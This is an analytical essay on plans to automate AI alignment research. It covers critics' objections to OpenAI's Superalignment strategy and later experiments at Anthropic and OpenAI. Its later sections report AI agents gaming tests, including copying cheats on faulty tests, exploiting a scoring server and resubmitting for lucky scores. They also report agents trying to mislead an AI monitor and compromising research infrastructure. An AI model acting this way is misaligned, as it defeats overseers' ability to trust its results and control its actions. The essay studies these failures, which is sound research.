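Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that an AI doing alignment research would need to be unusually well aligned, because it is so hard to notice when something has gone wrong. Leike partly agreed, and wanted people to examine this research more closely than other AI work because it would shape the next generation of systems.

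Leahy and Leike both thought that people must have the first human-level system under control before relying on it, so they disagreed less about the order than it first appears. Leike's distinction shows that such control does not require a complete theory of alignment, so it is a good answer to Leahy's objection as he worded it.

Yudkowsky's argument about the first try concerns systems that could kill everyone. One human-level system probably could not, any more than one human criminal could, so its developers would have a chance to learn from its failures. But OpenAI planned to run the researcher on vast amounts of computing power. If a system does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, a single copy that completes ten tasks a day would do so about once in 27 years, and 10,000 copies would do so about once a day. So even if each copy is only human-level, a system that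 is aligned enough to run as a single copy may be too dangerous to run as 10,000.

A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* considered it extremely important to use early AI systems to improve alignment, but saw "tons of ways" in which handing over the work could fail. The commenter therefore thought people should do alignment research in advance as well, which would also make them better judges of what the AI produced.

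Leahy publicly called Leike's distinction a sensible point, but he still wanted to know how OpenAI would make sure that the system was at human level "and no more".

### How long a system stays useful and safe

Mowshowitz had asked the same question. He thought a system below human level would be little use for research, one well above it might be impossible to align, and developers might not realise they had overshot. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance which abilities will appear when, and that a company could cross a critical line without noticing.

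The plan needs a period in which AI is capable enough to be useful for alignment research, but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. The length of this period depends on two things:

time available = (dangerous level − useful level) / speed of progress

If AI is already dangerous by the time it is capable enough to help with alignment research, there is no period when it is useful but not yet dangerous. OpenAI warned of this possibility in 2022, when it admitted that the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous. It hoped to avoid the problem with a "narrower" system that was good at alignment research but not at everything.

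Leike expected a workable period partly because language models were moving through the range of human ability fairly slowly, so developers could track their progress and be ready when the models became useful. Their skills were also uneven, so a model might become very good at research while it was still bad at deceiving people or escaping.

Uneven skills could also undermine the plan, because models might acquire dangerous abilities before useful ones. Leike admitted to Filan that it was "really difficult to know in which order" models would acquire their skills. He hoped research on predicting new abilities would help. Mowshowitz took the unevenness as a sign that there may be no such thing as a human-level AI to aim for.

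There are reasons to expect an AI to gain useful and dangerous skills together. Filan pointed out that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment. A commenter on Mowshowitz's critique added that it would have to study deception, people's blind spots, and ways to hide thoughts from interpretability tools. Another commenter replied that an AI doing alignment research would still be safer than one doing very advanced engineering, because it could be much less intelligent.

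Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, went further. According to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, they believed that good alignment research requires "consequentialist reasoning", a general ability to work out how to achieve goals, which a system could also use to gain power. Leike thought a much weaker system could clearly help with this research, and that his team could show this by experimenting with ordinary models.

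Mowshowitz accepted that weaker systems could help with some steps. But somebody would still have to do the remaining reasoning. If people did it, they would slow the whole project down, and output could not rise nearly as much as Leike wanted.

By late 2026, the most pessimistic version of this objection looked wrong, because the first systems useful for research were evidently not too dangerous to run. Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Anthropic's automated researchers had reduced several known alignment failures, without a catastrophe. These cases are weaker evidence for the safety of a system that does nearly all of the research while people read only a small part of it, since it would have far more opportunity to do harm.

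The proof also confirms that AI skills are uneven, because a system that finds a proof no mathematician could find is far above human level at that task, whatever its other weaknesses. Developers therefore have to measure each dangerous ability separately, as Leike intended, rather than rely on an overall level. Mowshowitz worried that developers would not know when their test models had become dangerous. Leike replied that they would have to solve this problem soon anyway, and that "every AI lab will want their competitors to be testing for this". This is a good reason to expect companies to attempt such tests, but it does not show that the tests will work.

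### Errors passed down the chain

OpenAI's plan requires a series of systems, each of which helps people align the next. Mowshowitz compared this to a game of telephone because he thought alignment is hard to measure precisely even under good conditions. He also thought that whoever does the aligning at each step is at a disadvantage against a more capable successor, so by default things only get worse.

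The overall risk can be large even if each handover is fairly reliable. If each has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, and one failure makes all later handovers fail too, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Chance that one handover succeeds | All of 5 succeed | All of 10 succeed | All of 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
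| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

The chance that a handover succeeds probably wouldn't stay constant. If it fell steadily from 99% at the first handover to 90% at the tenth, all ten would succeed about 57% of the time. Later failures would be both more likely and more dangerous, because they would involve the most capable systems.

Leike replied that people would pass on techniques but not flawed models, so a fault in one model would not automatically reach the next.

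To see how much this could help, suppose that each handover still has a 5% chance of making an aligned series misaligned, but that at every later handover people have some chance of correcting a misaligned one, for example by retraining from an earlier model.

| Chance of repair at each later handover | Chance that the tenth successor is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 91% |
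| 95% | 95% |

The last row shows Leike's case in its purest form. People start afresh with each successor, so earlier failures make no difference and the tenth successor is as likely to be aligned as the first. The top row shows Mowshowitz's case, in which alignment never comes back once it is lost. He wrote that one would have to think it possible to "recover" the lost alignment later in the process.

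Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in reply to Mowshowitz that people can recover alignment for as long as they can get useful intellectual work out of a system. He thought a misaligned model would lie only about particular things that were hard to check. He also expected that a human-level model would have difficulty lying to people successfully or coordinating its lies across many copies.

Repair works only if people notice that a proposed technique is bad, which is difficult if the flaw lies in the kind of research they judge poorly. Their tests must also not share a blind spot. If a test passes every flawed generation for the same reason, repeating it leaves the chance of repair near zero.

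Repair also has to come before a misaligned system does serious harm. In every row of the second table, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten successors is misaligned at some point. This may not matter much if people replace it in time, but if a single misaligned generation could take control or sabotage the tests, the chance of getting safely through all ten is still only 60%. Leike's reply is therefore strong for the early generations, which people can probably stop and study, but it gets weaker as the systems become more capable and take over more of the checking.

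### Cheating among many agents

The calculations treat each generation as a single system, but OpenAI wanted to run many copies that could build on one another's work. A fault can spread within one generation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, in which one agent's cheating led others to cheat.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade trying to get around the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, or reported the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

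Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These results come from several of them:

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |

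Some agents cheated even without a bad example to copy. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did.

He also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

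Ngo had expected copies of a misaligned model to have trouble coordinating their lies. These agents didn't have to coordinate, because reading another agent's work was enough to lead some of them to cheat. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, yet a third of the agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat themselves. This is a particular problem for OpenAI's plan, which relies on AI to check AI. A company that runs thousands of automated researchers would have to catch bad work and probably also keep the other researchers from seeing it, though Vaid did not test whether removing it helps.

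Another result supports Leike's reply about passing on techniques. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the difference nearly vanished (39% against 32%). This support is limited, however, because such notes are much simpler than a new training method and nobody had tried to hide anything in them.

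The model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. The Opus 5.5 result may therefore depend on the setting, but it shows that agents don't inevitably copy the cheats they see.

The experiments are limited evidence about an automated alignment researcher. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The agents broke a rule to get a passing result, which is far less serious than sabotaging research on their own successors. Even in the networks, the cheating did not spread to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But the calculation with 10,000 copies assumed that each one fails independently. If one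 copy's failure makes others more likely to fail in the same way, failures will come in clusters and be harder to contain.

### Whether it would speed up the wrong research

The final objection applies even if the automated researcher does exactly what people want. A system that can do alignment research can probably also help make AI more capable. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, saw little difference between an AI that can do alignment research, an AI that can improve AI capabilities, and AGI. He concluded that the plan would speed up AI progress and leave very little time to use the automated researcher. The AI researcher Nora Belrose asked why OpenAI wanted to build something "basically the same" as AGI instead of working directly on better ways to train and test models.

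Leike had raised the problem himself in 2022, when he conceded in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that a system much like the one he wanted might accelerate AI progress more than alignment. People who do alignment experiments spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers, so by the time AI made a real contribution to alignment, it might be automating all of machine learning research.

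His main answer was that this would happen anyway. He thought automation depended mostly on how capable models were, so he expected his team's work to make no difference to the overall speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz replied that this was an argument for deep pessimism. Ladish agreed that if such systems already existed, people might as well use them for alignment, but he did not see what made the acceleration "fine".

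Leike's answer is a reasonable defence of his own team, which was not trying to make models better at research, but it is less convincing as a defence of OpenAI, one of the companies doing most to make automated researchers possible. OpenAI had also written in 2022 that it planned to let outside alignment researchers use any model that became useful to them. Mowshowitz warned that releasing such a model generally would also give everyone an automated capabilities researcher, though he assumed OpenAI would avoid this, at least for commercial reasons.

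Leike also told Filan that if automation helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would benefit "a lot more because it's a smaller community". Whether this is true depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 300 alignment researchers have 3,000 person-years of work left, and 9,000 capabilities researchers need another 45,000 person-years to build a superintelligence. These numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend on their exact size.

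| What automation does | Time to finish alignment | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 5 years |
| Adds 9,000 AI researchers to each field | 4 months | 2.5 years |
| Makes everyone ten times as productive | 1 year | 6 months |

Leike's argument holds in the second row, where each field gets the same number of new workers, so the smaller field grows 31-fold while the larger one only doubles. In the third row, both fields speed up by the same factor, and alignment still finishes too late. A company that gave each field computing power in proportion to its current staff would get a similar result.

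Alignment research and capabilities research may not benefit equally from automation. Capabilities research may be easier to automate because its results are easier to measure. Another reason, given by a commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that developers can recover from a failure in capabilities research and try again, whereas some alignment failures may be permanent.

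Leike expected companies to be able to correct an imbalance. In 2022, the main limit on alignment research was a shortage of talented people, who are hard to find quickly. Once AI did the work, a company with inadequate alignment methods could move chips to the problem. He thought asking for more chips would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work that excited them. He also thought every developer would want its own AI to be aligned.

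Mowshowitz did not trust this incentive. He argued that a company that builds AGI first keeps much of the benefit but would suffer only a small fraction of the harm if the system killed everyone, so it has too little reason to invest in safety. Leike's experience gives some support to this view. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, as TIME's *Jan Leike* reports. OpenAI had publicly promised a large amount of computing power for this work.

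In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also suggested giving AI the tasks that help alignment most, such as deciding which problems to work on. He thought better priorities could make the field much more effective even if people still did all the engineering. But he added that choosing problems was probably the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt. The safest tasks to hand over therefore often speed up capabilities as much as alignment.

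He gave less weight to his last argument, which was that AI progress had come mostly from computing power and not from research. By the figures he cited, the computing power used in AI had doubled every 3.4 months and efficiency every 16 months, so over 16 months computing power grew 26-fold while research doubled efficiency. That trend offers little reassurance about what would happen once research was automated, which was the situation the critics were worried about. If automation made efficiency improve ten times as fast, efficiency would double every 1.6 months and overtake computing power as the main source of progress.

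The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that OpenAI should make a binding promise to abandon capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years. If it refused, he said, its talk of safety was "vacuous PR". Mowshowitz would have welcomed such a commitment, and thought that the team's existence already implied something close to it. But he saw a risk in making it binding, because a company that would have to stop if it failed has a strong motive to convince itself that it has succeeded.

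That is a reason to let someone outside the company judge the result, but only a weak reason to avoid the promise. Leike said in 2023 that the leading companies might have to slow down if alignment was not ready in time, but this was his view of what they should do and did not bind OpenAI.

### Who has to prove what

Wei Dai raised a question about the burden of proof that applies to all of these objections. In practice, critics had to show that a company's plan would fail, and he asked whether the company should morally have to show that it would work. If OpenAI's approach failed, he thought the company would likely either have an unaligned AGI or be very close to being able to build one and have no way to align it.

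Leike had already accepted part of this objection in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he wrote that the burden of proof is "always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned". This means a developer cannot cite the previous model's safety and leave critics to show what has changed.

Leike's rule is demanding, but it covers what a company must show before it trusts a system it has already built, whereas Dai was asking what the company must show before it starts building one. The difference matters most if the plan fails. A company that follows Leike's rule would decline to use a misaligned automated researcher, but it would still have the system, and its competitors might be only months behind.

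Dai also wanted much stronger theoretical foundations before the work began. Leike thought that conceptual arguments are always "on shaky ground" without theorems or experiments, and most experiments require a model to study. He wanted to start with weak models and gather evidence as they improved. That is a sensible way to learn, and the useful systems of 2026 show that models can improve a great deal without causing disaster. But Leike warned against relying too much on good early results, because AI systems that are not yet smarter than people do not present "the real problems".

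## What attempts to automate alignment research have shown

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan and long before anyone had built an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic, Leike's next employer, ran the main experiments with the idea two years later.

### The end of OpenAI's team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other research groups.

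Fortune reported later that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% of its computing power, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. These people said the company had repeatedly turned down requests for chips from the team, which led the work. The pledge was not to that team alone, so other groups could in principle have used some of the total.

This supports the critics who doubted that a company racing to build powerful AI would spend enough on alignment. It provides almost no evidence about whether people can supervise AI smarter than themselves, or whether an automated researcher would help. The team never had a model good enough to test the plan. Leike said in 2023 that GPT-4 was not smart enough to be of much use. He joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and kept working on the idea there.

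### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike, reported an experiment in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered.

The researchers ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each had its own workspace but could read a shared forum and the others' code. The agents thought of methods, wrote the programs, trained the models and sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a score but kept the correct answers hidden. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred, using a supervisor model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion.

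The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, while two of the researchers had recovered 23% in seven days of tuning older methods. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of their methods, which recovered 78% of the gap, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each type of example and weighs its label against the student's own first guess. Suppose that the supervisor picks reply A, and that it is right 70% of the time on such examples, whichever reply it picks. The student gives A only a 20% chance of being the better reply. Multiplying the odds gives

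(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58

which is a 37% chance that A is better. The student trains on this figure instead of the supervisor's verdict, and the method then repeats the calculation with the improved student.

Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that research is easier to judge than to do, at least for a problem with a clear score.

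The comparison with people favours the agents, which worked many more hours. They could also submit as many solutions as they liked to the test that produced the final score, so some of the 97% may come from fitting that test. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also helped on other tasks, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, where it did about twice as well as the best method tuned by people. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened results on code.

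Wen and colleagues also tried the method from the example above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The method needs a student whose first guesses are good enough to correct the supervisor, and here they were not. The researchers suspected that they had asked for those guesses in too simple a way. They tried only one method, so the others might still work on a large model.

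People chose the problem, the data and the measure, and left the agents to find ways to raise the score. They also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools. Agents with these directions did about four times as well as the people, while agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and did almost three times as well. More detailed instructions made the results worse. In early trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents that could first run a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

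### Ways around the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score that did not involve solving the problem:

| What the agents did | Why the score rose |
|---|---|
| Told the student to choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem | The most common answer was usually right |
| Ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge | The results showed which programs worked |
| Grouped programs by the AI model that had written them | Some groups contained more correct programs than others |
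| Trained many copies with different random settings and kept the luckiest | Some copies scored higher by chance |
| Changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted | A higher score revealed the correct answer |

The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game but had predicted none of these tricks. When they changed the setup to block some of them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it found, and concluded that people would have to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

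These tricks are fairly easy to understand once somebody has noticed them. They suggest a greater risk on harder problems, where an agent's shortcut might look like a real discovery and developers would have no second dataset to test it on.

### Repairing known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to everyday alignment work (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). In each run, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one problem, such as deception, sycophancy or reward hacking, in an openly available model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could read the research literature and had up to 48 hours. With each method, they could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, once an AI monitor had approved the code.

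Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve the model on every test to get a good score. For three tests, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the figures. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%.

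The agents made progress on all ten problems and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents mostly refined ideas people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

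For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people earned $150. But the people could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not regard this as a direct comparison. The results show that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people.

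The repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no real effect, the probability of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in a thousand. That figure is only rough because the ten measurements used the same questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

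The researchers later softened their claims. The revised paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and adds that the methods "largely" preserve other abilities.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan, and none of those reached the top three. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 and could read the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing. Anthropic thought the monitor had probably caught most of the cheating, so 2.4% is a minimum, but warned that this approach might not work with future models.

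### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of the central loop in OpenAI's plan, in which each model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general index of AI ability (158 against 156).

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

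This is direct evidence that a model can help align a slightly more capable one. It does not show that the method would work across a larger gap in capability, and the early Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. The final score also came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had used to improve the model. People had chosen the ten problems in advance, so the procedure did not include a search for problems they had not thought of.

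Chen and colleagues expect the work to slow down as the problems get harder. Some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so agents could no longer test a new idea every half hour. Alignment might therefore fall behind capabilities research, which gets faster feedback, even if automation speeds up both.

### AI in the companies' own research

By January 2026, Claude was doing much of the routine work in Leike's team. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that it produced almost all of the research code, which people had mostly written by hand a year earlier. It also did most of the reading of records of models' behaviour. Claude models had been able to pass the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

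In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that means 75 to 90 people with AI get as much done as 100 without it, AI makes each person roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. The models have improved a lot since then, but in 2023 Leike was hoping for at least a hundredfold increase.

OpenAI has set new targets since it dissolved the team. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman, its chief executive, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and a stronger system able to act as a researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that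 can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Under the 2023 plan, OpenAI would have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher by mid-2026 and solved the main technical problems by mid-2027. Its new date for an automated researcher is about eight months after the mid-2027 deadline. The goal is also different. Leike had said his team was not trying to train a better machine learning researcher, but OpenAI now wants a system that can do AI research in general, and says such a system could work on alignment too.

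In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

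The agents also caused a serious security problem. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that some had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed this. These incidents were far from the catastrophe critics feared in 2023, but they show that agents can become useful for research before their developers can fully control them. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement.

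OpenAI also reported that in August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for safety reasons. Use of chips for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Leike had hoped that companies would move chips to alignment if it fell behind, but OpenAI did not say how much of the work on other models concerned safety.

### Whether people can trust such research

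The two Anthropic experiments resemble the first stage of Joe Carlsmith's 2025 plan, which starts with research that people can check by experiment. Carlsmith distinguished between checking a piece of research and checking the process that produced it. If people had good evidence that a model reasoned honestly and well, they would not have to verify every result themselves.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts designing tests and measures as conceptual work. He expects companies to automate alignment experiments anyway, because the experiments require much the same skills as making AI more capable. Designing good measures is harder to automate, since there is no clear signal of success. He warns that training a model to score well on the best available measure could make it less aligned than training it according to the researchers' best judgement.

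Two findings from 2026 seem to disagree about how much agents still need people for ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. The tasks probably explain the difference. Chen and colleagues had already built the tests, so their agents only had to raise the scores. The agents in the other study were creating new tests, and they were also not good enough at locating reward hacks. Agents therefore seem to need the most help deciding what to measure and noticing when a measure has failed.

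Leike does not think this has to stop the project. He counts automated alignment research among the hard, fuzzy tasks, and he admits that his team made little progress on these in 2025, although much of its scalable oversight research focused on them. But he points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong training and automated audits. Models that lack good judgement about which ideas are promising could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. He also expects people to understand the work of a human-level alignment researcher, because it is their own field.

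A reader of his essay objected that science corrects its mistakes because different groups make different ones. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, and repeating an experiment will not reveal it. The reader also doubted that people could pick out the fuzzy parts of the work and check only those, because even a simple coding task involves dozens of judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report.

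Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may eventually design their own measures of alignment. A flaw in one of these measures would affect all later research that used it. People could ask an agent to choose a few key papers for them to check carefully, but they would then have to trust its choice.

Anthropic hopes that agents will discover better weak-to-strong methods, which it could then use to train agents for fuzzier work, a form of bootstrapping. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a harder task without some way of judging the harder task. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 gives this objection some support. A method that had worked well on small models brought no clear improvement on a large one, and the researchers found this out only because they had a score.

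Wen and colleagues designed their experiment and understood their agents' methods, but did not foresee how the agents would cheat. So although Leike is right that people can still follow what the agents do, the reader's objection is hard to dismiss, because somebody who understands a result may still not know which mistake to look for.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure this problem before anyone relies on automated research. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a project that finished after the agents' training data ends, and see whether they reach the right conclusions. They could also have one group of agents hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many a second group finds when working with people. Unlike a rising score on a given problem, these tests would show whether agents can judge evidence.
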